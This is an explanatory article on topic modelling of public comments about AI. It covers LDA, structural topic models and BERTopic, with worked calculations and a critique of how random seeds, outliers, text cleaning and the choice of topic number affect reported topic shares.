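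Suppose the algorithm has reached "friend" in the sample comment. Of the comment's four other stems, three are currently assigned to topic 1 and one to topic 2. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, $\beta$ be 0.01 and $V$ be 1,000.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Other words in the comment with this topic ($n_{dk}$) | 3 | 1 |
| Other uses of "friend" with this topic ($n_{kw}$) | 20 | 2 |
| All other words with this topic ($n_k$) | 200 | 100 |
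| Result of the formula | 3.1 × 20.01 / 210 = 0.295 | 1.1 × 2.01 / 110 = 0.020 |
| Probability | 94% | 6% |

The last row shows each result divided by their sum, 0.315. The algorithm then draws a topic with those probabilities, so "friend" will probably go to topic 1 but has about one chance in 16 of going to topic 2. These probabilities depend on the rest of the comment, so if one of the other stems had topic 1 and three had topic 2, the probability of topic 1 would fall to 65%.

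Each draw changes the counts used in later draws, and this is how topics form. As more uses of "friend" go to topic 1, the next use becomes more likely to go there, and so do the words that appear with "friend". Griffiths and Steyvers describe the result as a compromise between having few topics in each document and few words in each topic.

Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, tested the procedure on 16 artificial documents that they had generated from two known topics. One topic gave equal probability to "money", "loan" and "bank", and the other to "river", "stream" and "bank". After 64 passes through the documents, the algorithm had separated the two topics. It estimated the probabilities at 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39 for the first topic and 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 for the second, where the true values were all one third. "Bank" belonged to both topics, so the algorithm assigned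 each use of it to a topic based on the other words in the document.

Analysts discard the early passes, known as the burn-in, because those passes still reflect the random start. Magsarjav and colleagues ran 1,000 passes and treated the first 100 as burn-in. Even long runs can end with somewhat different topics if they start from different random seeds.

Blei and colleagues fitted LDA by another method, variational inference. It divides each word among all the topics, such as 94% to one and 6% to another, instead of drawing a single topic. The algorithm alternates between updating these fractions and updating the document's mixture to search a simpler family of distributions for the closest match to the exact answer. The updates are not random, but the result can still depend on the starting values.

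### Naming the topics

The final counts from fitting give the probability of each word in each topic and the share of each topic in each document. If the draw in the example puts "friend" in topic 1, that topic has four of the sample comment's five stems. With the imaginary counts included, the topic's share of the comment is 4.1 / 5.2, or 79%.

LDA produces numbered topics, and a researcher usually names each one by reading its most probable words. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news articles and named one of them "Education". Its top words began with "school", "students", "schools", "education" and "teachers", but the top 15 also included "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti". Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy led Haiti in the 1980s. The name fits most of the list, but anyone who used this topic to measure how much newspapers wrote about education would also count some Haitian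 politics.

A topic's most probable words can be uninformative because they are common in other topics too. For example, "AI" might top nearly every list in a corpus about AI. A measure called FREX helps by ranking words on both how frequent they are in a topic and how exclusive they are to it. *stm* (Roberts and colleagues) applies FREX to American political blogs from 2008. One topic's most probable words included "bush", "said", "presid" and "hous", while its FREX words included "cheney", "rove" and "waterboard". The most probable words suggest general coverage of the presidency, but the FREX words suggest a dispute over how the administration behaved.

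Roberts and colleagues recommend also reading the documents with the largest share of each topic. This is a better check than the word lists alone, because a reader can see what people were using the words to say. But it favours the clearest cases, and a document that is 95% about one topic may be a poor guide to the many documents in which that topic has a share of 20%.

When several readers name a topic, the name depends less on one person's judgment, but it is still an interpretation. In *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), a study of public discussion of AI art, two people and four language models proposed names for topics found with an algorithm other than LDA. The study calls the agreed names "interpretive outputs, not ground-truth descriptions of the topics".

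### Two ways to calculate a topic share

There are two common ways to get from the mixtures to a topic's share of the corpus. An analyst can average the topic's share across all documents, or assign each document to its largest topic and count the documents. Suppose a corpus has ten comments and two topics:

| Comments | Companionship | Manners | Largest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 40% | Companionship |
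| 4 | 10% | 90% | Manners |

Companionship has an average share of (6 × 60% + 4 × 10%) / 10 = 40%, but is the largest topic in 60% of the comments. A report based on averages would therefore name manners as the leading topic, while one based on counts would name companionship. Both methods are valid, but the average estimates how much of a typical comment concerns a topic, and the count estimates how many comments concern that topic more than any other. Readers need to know which method the analyst used to interpret the percentage.

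Both figures differ from the proportion of people who mention a topic at all, which would be 100% for each topic in this example because every comment contains some of both. An analyst could count the comments in which a topic's share exceeds a threshold, such as 20%, but the result would depend on the threshold.

Comment length can also affect a topic's measured share. Averaging the documents' topic mixtures gives each document the same weight, while dividing a topic's words by all the words in the corpus gives longer documents more weight. If one person writes 500 words about copyright and nine people write 50 words each about privacy, copyright accounts for 10% of the documents but 53% of the words.

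Because the topic shares within each document add up to 100%, one topic's share can grow only if others shrink. If a person writes two sentences about privacy and then adds four about jobs, privacy's share of the comment falls from 100% to about a third, even though the person is no less concerned about privacy.

Some of the corpus also goes to topics with no clear subject. In the political blogs, the largest of the 20 topics had "one", "like" and "get" as its top words, and Roberts and colleagues judged it "not very interpretable". Analysts may want to leave such a topic out of a report on public concerns. If they drop a topic that holds a fifth of the corpus and rescale the rest to 100%, another topic's share rises from 20% to 25%.

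### The structural topic model

Political scientists often want to know how topics differ between groups, such as supporters of two parties. They usually fit LDA and then compared the groups' average topic shares. But LDA assumes that every document's mixture comes from the same distribution, even though the researcher is looking for differences between authors. Roberts, Stewart and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses*, proposed the structural topic model, which uses information about the author or document when fitting the model. They wanted to make it cheaper to analyze survey answers that people write in their own words, which researchers had mostly coded by hand.

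The model replaces LDA's single Dirichlet distribution with one that depends on the document's characteristics:

$$\theta_d\sim\text{LogisticNormal}(X_d\gamma,\Sigma)$$

$X_d$ lists the characteristics, such as the author's age or party, and $\gamma$ contains the effect of each characteristic on each topic, as in an ordinary regression. With the logistic-normal distribution, the model draws scores from a bell-shaped curve around the regression's predictions and converts them into shares that add up to 1. $\Sigma$ allows topics to be correlated, so people who write a lot about privacy might also write more about surveillance.

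A second part of the model allows groups to use different words for the same topic. For an author in group $g$, the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp(m_w+\kappa_{kw}+\kappa_{gw}+\kappa_{gkw})$$

The term $m_w$ reflects how common the word is overall. The other three terms adjust it for the topic, the group, and the group's way of discussing that topic. Roberts and colleagues (2013) used this part of the model to compare how news agencies covered China. Within a topic about Taiwan, the Associated Press tended to use words such as "elect", "democrat" and "vote", while the Chinese state agency Xinhua tended to use "one-china", "province" and "reunif".

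The 2014 paper applies the model to an experiment on immigration. Some participants were encouraged to worry about immigration, others were only asked to think about it, and all of them wrote down their thoughts. One of the three topics featured words such as "job", "tax", "welfar" and "crime". Encouraging participants to worry raised this topic's average share of an answer by 28 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 23 to 33. The topic's estimated share was 20% among Democrats in the comparison group and 54% among Republicans in the group encouraged to worry.

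Roberts and colleagues also compared the method with the two-stage use of LDA on simulated data, where they knew the true relationship between topics and characteristics. LDA often got the effect roughly right, but its estimates varied considerably more than the method's and tended to understate the effects of characteristics measured on a continuous scale.

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a study that used structural topic models to compare AI policies from China, the European Union and the United States, and found significant differences in priorities. The method could also suit a public consultation that asks people for their age or occupation, but an analyst of Reddit comments may know little more than the forum and the date.

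When a comment has few words, the model's estimate of its topics depends heavily on what is typical of the commenter's group. A teacher's brief, ambiguous comment may therefore appear to be about cheating partly because other teachers wrote about cheating. Using the group's comments this way can improve estimates for the group, but they are weak evidence of what that teacher meant.

### Why short comments are difficult

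LDA groups words into topics based on which words appear in the same documents, and short comments contain few pairs of words. A comment with five words left after cleaning contains 10 pairs. Thirty such comments contain 150 words but only 300 pairs, while a single 150-word document contains 11,175.

The estimated mixtures are also unstable for short comments. In the worked example, topic 1 had a 79% share of the sample comment after the draw assigned "friend" to topic 1, but its share would have been 60% if the draw had gone the other way. In a document of 150 words, changing one word's topic would move the share by less than one percentage point. Steyvers and Griffiths recommend averaging over several draws when comparing short documents, which reduces the noise from any single draw but can't add information missing from the comment.

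Settings designed for longer texts can make matters worse. Steyvers and Griffiths suggest setting $\alpha$ to 50 divided by the number of topics, which they found to work well on many collections. This adds the equivalent of 50 imaginary words to every document, spread evenly across the topics. The educational texts in their main example averaged about 150 words, enough to outweigh the imaginary ones. But suppose a model has 20 topics and assigns all the words in a five-word comment to the same one. That topic's estimated share of the comment would be only (5 + 2.5) / (5 + 50), or 14%. The other 86% would go to topics that were not assigned to any of the comment's words.

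A common remedy is to pool comments into longer documents before fitting the model, for example by joining all the comments from one author or one discussion thread. This provides many more word pairs, but a topic share then describes an author or a thread instead of a single comment. Pooling by author also stops prolific commenters from dominating the average, but it doesn't lengthen the documents of people who commented only once.

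Pooling by thread helps with those people because it joins their comments to the replies around them, but it also mixes the views of people who disagree. If one person asks for friendlier chatbots and another replies that chatbots should never imitate friendship, the pooled document contains both views and the model can't separate them. Words that appear together may reflect an argument between two people rather than a connection either person made. An analyst can use the pooled documents to learn the topics' word lists and then estimate a mixture for each original comment, but that estimate still depends on the comment's few words.

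Another option is to assume that each short comment has exactly one topic. Blei and colleagues found this assumption too limiting for large collections of longer documents, but it is more plausible for a tweet. *Pseudo-document simulation for comparing LDA, GSDMM and GPM topic models* compares LDA with two models of this kind on Twitter data. These models can use all of a comment's words to choose its one topic, but they would have to assign the sample comment to either friendship or manners, when it is about both.

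## How embedding clustering groups comments

LDA has to learn from the corpus alone which words belong together, and short comments give it little to learn from. Embedding clustering starts with a language model that has already learned this from a large amount of other text. The model turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings lie close together. A second algorithm looks for groups of nearby comments, and each group becomes a topic. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) introduced a program that combines these steps, and researchers now often use the program on comments about AI.

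### From a comment to a vector

A sentence encoder produces the embeddings. Developers train it on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, so that paired texts have similar embeddings and unrelated texts don't. MiniLM, a common small encoder, represents any comment as 384 numbers, none of which has a meaning a reader could name.

Such a list of numbers is a vector. The usual measure of how close two vectors lie is cosine similarity:

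$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an encoder used only three numbers and produced these vectors, each with a length of 3:

| Comment | Vector | Similarity to the sample comment |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't want a chatbot that pretends to be my friend, but it should be polite." | (2, 1, 2) | 1 |
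| "I love that my AI companion acts like a real friend." | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 |
| "Stop selling AI chips abroad." | (2, −2, −1) | 0 |

For the second comment, the calculation is (2 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (3 × 3) = 8/9. Its writer disagrees with the writer of the sample comment, but both comments are about chatbots as friends, so a real encoder might also place them close together.

Encoders can use word order and small words such as "not", so the text needs less cleaning than it would for LDA. Qi and colleagues still removed stop words from their Reddit comments before running BERTopic, which probably deleted some negations the encoder could have used.

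### From vectors to topics

Vectors with hundreds of dimensions are hard to group because, as the number of dimensions grows, the distance from a comment to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest. Grootendorst therefore reduces the number of dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP. UMAP finds each comment's nearest neighbours, often 15. It then arranges all the comments in a space with fewer dimensions, often five, by pulling neighbours together and pushing other comments apart.

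Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions in this smaller space. In effect, it links all comments that lie within a certain distance of each other, then gradually reduces that distance. Large groups break into smaller ones, and isolated comments drop out. Roughly speaking, HDBSCAN keeps the groups that hold together over the widest range of distances. The analyst sets the minimum size of a group but not the number of groups. HDBSCAN labels any comment outside the groups it keeps as an outlier.

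The last step finds words to describe each group. Class-based TF-IDF joins all of a group's comments into one long document and gives word $t$ in group $c$ the score

$$W_{t,c}=tf_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{tf_t}\right)$$

Here $tf_{t,c}$ is the number of times the word appears in the group, $tf_t$ is the number of times it appears across all groups, and $A$ is the average number of words per group. Suppose the groups average 1,000 words. In one of them, "chatbot" appears 60 times, out of 600 overall, and "friend" appears 40 times, out of 50 overall. With natural logarithms, "friend" scores 40 × log(1 + 1,000/50) = 122, while "chatbot" scores 60 × log(1 + 1,000/600) = 59. "Friend" therefore comes first in the group's description, even though "chatbot" appears more often.

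Most of the randomness in this process comes from UMAP, so different random seeds can produce different topics. According to UMAP's documentation, fixing the seed makes a run exactly repeatable but slower, because it disables some parallel processing. HDBSCAN makes no random choices. The embeddings can also vary slightly between runs. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI affect conspiracy beliefs, used an OpenAI encoder and notes that embedding the same texts again can shift the boundaries between groups. Its analyses all use one saved set of groups.

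### Comments that fit no group

The outlier group is often large. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used BERTopic to study Reddit posts about teenagers' relationships with AI companions. A language model extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, and an OpenAI encoder turned each quotation into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The researchers set UMAP to eight neighbours and five dimensions, and HDBSCAN to a minimum group size of 35. This produced 62 topics, the largest with 6.7% of the quotations, and left 6,435 quotations (37.7%) as outliers. The researchers had compared 392 runs using a score that penalized outliers, so careless settings probably don't explain the large outlier group.

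Studies of other subjects report similar rates. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how the QAnon conspiracy theory damages relationships, discarded 35.3% of its sentences as outliers. In *Just the Facts*, the outlier share rose from 41% to 50% as the minimum group size rose from 10 to 25. The share reached 64.6% in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of 20,040 posts by AI agents on their own social network.

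A low outlier rate isn't necessarily better. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* ran BERTopic on 270,929 posts and comments with a minimum group size of 541. Depending on the run, 1.5% or 5.2% were outliers, but BERTopic found 5 or 11 topics, compared with 18 for LDA. Topics that broad would be of little use to someone looking for specific requests.

Leaving out the outliers raises the share of every remaining topic. Namvarpour and colleagues combined their topics into seven themes. The largest, on the moral, social and academic harms of depending on a chatbot, contained 3,068 quotations, or 18% of all quotations but 29% of those BERTopic had grouped. Neither figure measures how often teenagers mention these harms unprompted, because the researchers had told the language model to prioritize passages about dependence and distress.

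Dropping the outliers can distort the ranking of topics, because they are not a random selection of comments. HDBSCAN groups comments on a subject most easily when many people write about it in similar ways. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 comments concern jobs and another 200 concern privacy. The comments about jobs resemble one another, so HDBSCAN groups 180 of them. The comments about privacy are more varied, so it groups only 100. If it groups 620 comments in total, jobs will make up 29% of them and privacy 16%, although equal numbers of people raised each subject.

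New and rare concerns are especially likely to be missed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in cybercrime forums, set a minimum of 10 threads per topic and acknowledges that emerging AI subjects may fall into the outlier group. Officials looking for minority concerns in a consultation should therefore read a sample of the outliers.

Some analysts instead assign every outlier to a topic. Qi and colleagues did this, and their ten largest topics still held only 29% of the comments, with the rest spread over more than 200 topics. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) started with 39.7% of comments as outliers and assigned each outlier to the nearest topic. The topic shares then cover the whole corpus, but they include many comments that HDBSCAN had not placed in any group.

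Changing the settings to produce fewer outliers may have a similar drawback. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, concluded from 1,140 BERTopic runs that reducing outliers this way mainly enlarges the biggest topics. The evidence is mixed, however, because the correlation between the number of outliers and Compton's measure of imbalance was −0.55 in the smaller corpus and 0.57 in the larger one.

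K-means, an older clustering algorithm, has no outlier group, so it puts every comment in a group, even one that reads "lol same". The analyst chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ points as centres. It assigns each comment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its comments, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means is repeatable only if $k$ and the starting centres are both the same, and programs usually choose the starting centres at random. Compton describes it as repeatable once the analyst has set $k$, which omits the second condition.

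K-means gives percentages of the whole corpus, as readers usually expect, but it includes doubtful comments in the topics without marking them. HDBSCAN separates them out, which is more useful as long as the analyst reports how many there are.

### Comments with several requests

HDBSCAN and k-means normally put each comment in one group, so at most one of the sample comment's two requests can count. If the comment falls between a group about AI companions and one about manners, HDBSCAN may treat it as an outlier, and then neither request counts. Requests that people add as an afterthought are the most likely to go uncounted. If 100 comments ask for politeness but 70 of them are mainly about something else, a politeness topic might contain only the other 30.

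Comments that combine the same subjects can also form their own cluster. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) analyzes embeddings mathematically, assuming that each document is a mixture of topics, as in LDA. Under that assumption, a cluster is a set of documents with similar mixtures. If enough people objected to fake friendship and asked for politeness in the same comment, those comments could form a cluster, and its share of all comments would not measure how common either subject was.

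Splitting comments into sentences before embedding them, a common remedy, would not help with the sample comment, which is a single sentence. Splitting it at the comma would separate the requests, but the second half, "but it should be polite", does not mention a chatbot, so the encoder might place it with comments about how people should behave.

Splitting also changes what a percentage means. In Namvarpour and colleagues' study, the theme about the costs of dependence accounted for 18% of the quotations but appeared in 1,730 of the 3,930 posts, or 44%. Neither figure is a percentage of people, because some of the 3,523 authors wrote more than one post.

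Long comments pose another problem because encoders process only a limited amount of text. BERTopic's online guide, *Tips & Tricks*, warns that the program cuts off documents of several paragraphs and recommends splitting them or estimating a mixture of topics for each document afterwards. The encoder in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) processes at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 100 English words. That was enough for the study's video titles, but if a consultation response began with 100 words of praise for medical AI, followed by two pages on job losses, this encoder would process only the praise.

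### What encoders respond to besides meaning

Two comments can also have similar embeddings because they come from the same source or use the same style. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers often train encoders on batches of text from a single source, so texts from different sources can occupy different regions of the embedding space. Platform jargon and language have similar effects. When the researchers embedded summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French, the main dimension of variation separated the two languages almost perfectly.

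In another test, Fan and colleagues clustered newspaper articles together with summaries of bills in the US Congress. They measured purity, the extent to which each cluster contains documents from a single subject category, where 1 is perfect. With the MiniLM encoder, purity rose from 0.35 to 0.51 after they removed the directions in the embeddings that predicted a document's source. All ten encoders in the study improved on this test. An analyst who pools Reddit comments with formal consultation responses could therefore get topics that partly reflect how people write in each setting.

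This correction works only for characteristics the analyst has recorded, such as platform or language. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it can also distort real differences. If teachers' forums discuss cheating more than other forums do, removing everything that predicts the forum may remove some of what the encoder captured about cheating.

Embeddings also partly reflect whether a person or a language model wrote the text, according to research reviewed in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026). As more people use chatbots to draft consultation responses, some responses may end up in the same topic partly because a chatbot wrote them.

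### Compared with LDA

Embedding clustering often does better than LDA on short texts, but not always. Some comparisons measure coherence, which is how strongly a topic's leading words are associated with each other in a set of texts. *BERTopic for Topic Modeling of Hindi Short Texts* (2025) found that BERTopic scored much higher than LDA on a coherence measure called $c_v$. *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025), which used more than 24,000 Dutch-language accounts of daily life in Belgium, found that LDA scored higher on $c_v$ but BERTopic scored higher on three other coherence measures.

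Other studies compare the groups with categories that people assigned. In *TopiCLEAR* (2025), embedding clusters captured a "pop culture" category of tweets that LDA did not clearly isolate. In *TriTopic*, Egger (2026) measured the match with normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 1 when the groups match the categories perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Egger developed a rival to both methods and ran LDA with its default settings.

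| Comparison | Texts | Measure | BERTopic | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BERTopic for Topic Modeling of Hindi Short Texts* | Short texts in Hindi | $c_v$ | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* | Accounts of daily life in Dutch | $c_v$ | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Egger | News items | NMI | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Egger | Scientific abstracts | NMI | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The contrast between Egger's news items and abstracts fits the explanation that LDA struggles with short documents, since the abstracts are longer and full of technical terms that distinguish their fields.

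Embedding clustering has a clearer advantage when comments are in several languages. An English comment and its French translation share few words, so LDA tends to produce separate topics for each language. The encoder in the Brazilian study supports more than 50 languages, and encoders of this kind can place translations near each other. But Fan and colleagues' Swiss results suggest that analysts should check whether their topics still divide by language.

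Embedding clustering is harder to inspect than LDA because the similarity between two comments' embeddings depends on millions of numbers inside the encoder. The words BERTopic lists for a topic don't explain why its comments were grouped, because the program selects those words after forming the group. Embeddings can also blur distinctions that word counts preserve. Egger gives the example of two hotel reviews, one praising the breakfast buffet and the other the dinner, which may be grouped into one topic about food.

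*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* applied both LDA and BERTopic to the same comments. BERTopic isolated a group of comments in which "LLM" meant the Master of Laws degree. LDA could not separate these from other discussions of degrees. But the version with 11 BERTopic topics had no equivalent of LDA's topics on AI replacing workers and on pay and careers. An analyst using only that version could have concluded that people in education forums had little to say about AI and jobs.

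## How results change with the random seed and the settings

Running the same program on the same comments twice can produce two different sets of topics. The results of LDA and embedding clustering both depend on the random seed and on settings the analyst chooses, such as the number of topics. A single set of percentages looks more reliable than it is if another seed or a slightly different setting would have changed the topic shares.

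### Why different seeds give different topics

An algorithm that fits a topic model typically starts from a random arrangement and makes many small changes, most of which make the topics fit the pattern of words in the corpus better. It tends to end at a local optimum, an arrangement that no small change would improve. A very different arrangement might fit just as well or better, but the algorithm can't reach it without first making the fit worse.

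Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of four kinds of comment: teachers on cheating, teachers on jobs, students on cheating and students on jobs. A two-topic model could divide them by subject (cheating and jobs) or by author (teachers and students), and both divisions may fit equally well. To switch between them, the algorithm would have to move half the comments, and the first few moves would make both topics less distinct, so the random start determines which division the analyst sees. Cheating would have a 50% share in one division and no topic of its own in the other.

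Gibbs sampling sometimes accepts a change that worsens the fit, so it could eventually move from one division to the other, but this might take far more passes than anyone runs. K-means can also get stuck in one division. BERTopic's results vary mainly because of UMAP.

Political scientists also call these competing solutions local modes, the subject of Roberts, Stewart and Tingley's (2016) book chapter *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*. By default, their *stm* package calculates a starting point from the word counts instead of choosing one at random. People who use the same data and settings should then get the same topics, but another starting point might give topics that are as good or better.

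### Measuring agreement between runs

The Jaccard index compares two topics by their leading words. It is the number of words that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose one run has a topic with the leading words "friend, companion, lonely, chatbot, talk" and another has "friend, companion, lonely, love, relationship". The lists share three words and contain seven different words between them, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. The index is lower than the proportion of each list that is shared, so two lists of equal length that share half their words score only one third.

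Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, ran LDA ten times on Wikipedia articles with different settings. They picked a topic about storms from one run and looked for its counterpart in the others. Even the least similar counterpart shared nine of its ten leading words with the original topic and had "season" in place of "damage". The Jaccard index for that pair is 9/11, or 0.82.

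Topics come out in no particular order, so topic 3 in one run may correspond to topic 11 in the next. The analyst therefore has to match them before comparing them. Suppose each of two runs has two topics, and these are the Jaccard indexes for their ten-word lists:

| | Run 2, topic 1 | Run 2, topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, topic 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Run 1, topic 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

A greedy method first takes the best pair, which has an index of 0.43. That leaves a pair with no words in common, so the average is 0.21. The Hungarian method finds the set of pairs with the highest total. Here, those pairs have indices of 0.33 and 0.25, for an average of 0.29. In preliminary tests, Magsarjav and colleagues found that the choice between the two methods made little difference.

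Either way, each topic can match at most one topic from the other run. If the second run splits a topic in two, one half is matched with the original and the other is matched with a different topic or left unmatched.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares how two runs group the documents, so it needs no matching. It considers every possible pair of comments and counts the pairs that both runs put in the same topic. Some of these would coincide by chance, so the index adjusts for that, much as Cohen's kappa does:

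$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{M-E}$$

Here $S$ is the number of pairs that both runs put in the same topic, $E$ is the number expected by chance given the sizes of the topics, and $M$ is the number of pairs that each run puts in the same topic, averaged over the two runs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated groupings score about 0.

Suppose the first run puts comments 1, 2 and 3 in one topic and 4, 5 and 6 in another, and the second run moves comment 3 to the second topic. Of the 15 possible pairs of comments, the first run puts 6 together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 are together in both. Chance would produce an average of 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 shared pairs, and the average of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Moving one comment has a large effect because there are only six. In the example of teachers and students, the division by subject and the division by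 author would have an ARI of about 0.

Egger puts the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between runs of standard implementations at about 0.72. Few researchers report this kind of figure. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 35 papers that proposed new topic models based on neural networks and found that none had compared the models' stability.

### Six runs on comments about AI in education

*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* discloses more than most papers about how much its topics varied. For their main results, the researchers fitted LDA with 18 topics and seed 42. They discarded one topic as incoherent, named the other 17 and grouped them into five broad clusters. They also fitted the model with five other seeds and matched the topics between every pair of runs.

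The matched topics had an average Jaccard index of 0.34, which means their word lists shared about half their words. Two lists of 25 words would have 12 or 13 in common.

The researchers accept that their 17 topic names describe the result for seed 42, but they consider the themes more stable than the exact word lists. They may be right, since a topic can still be about cheating if "paper" replaces "essay" in its word list. But they give no topic shares for the other seeds, and the four largest topics are so close in size that a modest change in the topics could put any of them first. Misconduct Enforcement has 12.1% of the records, AI Detection & False Accusations 10.8%, Deliberative AI Discourse 10.7% and Career & Personal Economic Anxiety 10.2%.

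Part of the variation may come from the software. The researchers used gensim, which fits LDA by variational inference. Hoyle and colleagues cite a warning that one form of variational inference, widely used through gensim, may be particularly problematic for topic models. They preferred Gibbs sampling, which might have given steadier topics on the same comments.

The education researchers also ran BERTopic six times, requesting between 10 and 15 topics. Five of the runs produced the same 5 topics, and the run that requested 12 produced 11. Identical results are what one would expect, because the researchers' configuration gives a single UMAP seed and BERTopic merges topics to meet a request only after HDBSCAN has formed its groups. The researchers took the identical runs as confirmation that BERTopic had found a single stable solution, but these runs don't show how the topics would change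 with another seed. The run with 11 topics needs explaining, because requesting 12 could not have affected how many groups HDBSCAN found. One possible cause is a small difference in the embeddings.

Two people then each reviewed the topics that LDA had assigned to a sample of 583 posts and corrected them where necessary. They chose the same topic for only 43% of the posts (a kappa of 0.38), even though seeing LDA's assignments could have made them more likely to agree. They agreed on the broad cluster for 62% (a kappa of 0.53). More than a quarter of their substantive disagreements were among three topics: teachers enforcing the rules, detection software and false accusations, and personal stories of misconduct cases. A post by a student who faces punishment because of a detector's result could reasonably go in any of them.

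The researchers sensibly responded by basing their interpretation on the five clusters, but they didn't do so consistently. For example, they describe an "enforcement surge" from September 2023, when the average share of Misconduct Enforcement rose from 8.8% to 12.5%. Misconduct Enforcement is one of the three topics that the coders often confused, and the analysis used only the topics from seed 42.

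### Why repeatable results can be wrong

Publishing the seed lets other people reproduce a result, but it doesn't make the result more accurate. Another seed would have been just as legitimate and might have given a different answer. Agreement between many seeds is better evidence, though the runs could all be wrong in the same way.

Magsarjav and colleagues tested this with artificial corpora, for which they knew the correct answer. They generated 50 corpora of 1,000 documents each from the same 10 topics, then fitted LDA to every corpus 50 times with different seeds. They repeated this for five kinds of topic, ranging from completely separate vocabularies to heavily overlapping ones.

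The runs generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. The gap was widest when the researchers compared the probabilities of all the words, and narrower when they compared only the top ten. But when the true topics shared no words, the top ten words from a run matched the true ones at least as well as they matched those from other runs. This result is hard to interpret because each of those true topics had 100 equally probable words, and so no real top ten.

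Runs can produce the same wrong answer because they use the same documents, assumptions and settings. If one of these biases the estimates, it does so in every run. Comparing the runs reveals only the errors that differ between them.

Real comments are probably harder for LDA to model than these documents, which had 100 to 300 words and came from a process that closely followed LDA's assumptions.

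### Choosing the number of topics

The number of topics affects each topic's share of the comments. If each comment counts towards one topic, the average share is 5.6% in a model with 18 topics and 20% in a model with 5. A topic with 12% of the comments is therefore large in the first model and small in the second, so comparing shares across studies with different numbers of topics can be misleading.

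Researchers often try several numbers of topics and choose the one with the best score. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, the score combined coherence with how much the topics' word lists differed. With seed 42, coherence was 0.528 for 18 topics and 0.525 for 19. But across the six seeds, coherence for 18 topics averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.010, about three times the gap between 18 and 19. The researchers used the other seeds to test 15, 18 and 20 topics, but not 19. Their results make 18 a reasonable choice but don't show that it is better than 19.

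Another approach is to choose the number that gives the most repeatable topics. For this purpose, Magsarjav and colleagues defined a measure called Instability. For a single corpus, it is

$$\text{Instability}=\sqrt{(1-m)^2+v^2}$$

where $m$ is the average similarity between runs and $v$ is the variance of that similarity. Zero means that every run gives the same topics. The variance usually has little effect. With an average of 0.336 and a standard deviation of 0.033, the figures for 18 topics in the education study, Instability would be 0.66, which is almost exactly 1 − 0.336.

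In the artificial corpora, Instability usually reached a minimum, levelled off or changed noticeably near the true number of 10 topics. This pattern was clearest when the topics had separate vocabularies and weakest when their vocabularies overlapped most. Coherence also indicated 10 topics when the vocabularies were separate, but it indicated fewer when they overlapped.

The researchers then tried the method on more than 18,000 posts from 20 online newsgroups. The leading words were most repeatable at about 20 topics, but coherence kept rising beyond 20, and the full word probabilities were most repeatable at 13, the smallest number tested. There may be no single correct number of topics for a real corpus. A minister who wants a summary might prefer 8 broad topics, while a designer who needs to distinguish requests for politeness from objections to fake friendship might need 50.

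### Cleaning and other settings

The analyst also has to decide how to clean the text. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that these decisions have "profound effects" on the results of real models. They also argue that researchers' theories are usually too vague to determine which words to keep. For example, a theory about why people fear AI is unlikely to specify whether "polite" and "political" should share a stem. Seven yes-or-no cleaning decisions produce 128 possible versions of a corpus, but most reports analyze only one of them.

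Deciding which comments to include has a similar effect. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, a language model identified 6.5% of the records as irrelevant, many of them about the Master of Laws degree. When the researchers removed these and fitted LDA again with 18 topics and seed 42, the new topics had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 with the old ones. Most topics changed considerably, but the old and new versions of the AI detection topic shared 22 of their 25 words, an index of 0.79.

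Removing those irrelevant records therefore changed the topics about as much as changing the seed did. However, even with the same seed, removing documents makes the algorithm apply the same random numbers to different words, so some of the change could come from what is in effect a new random start.

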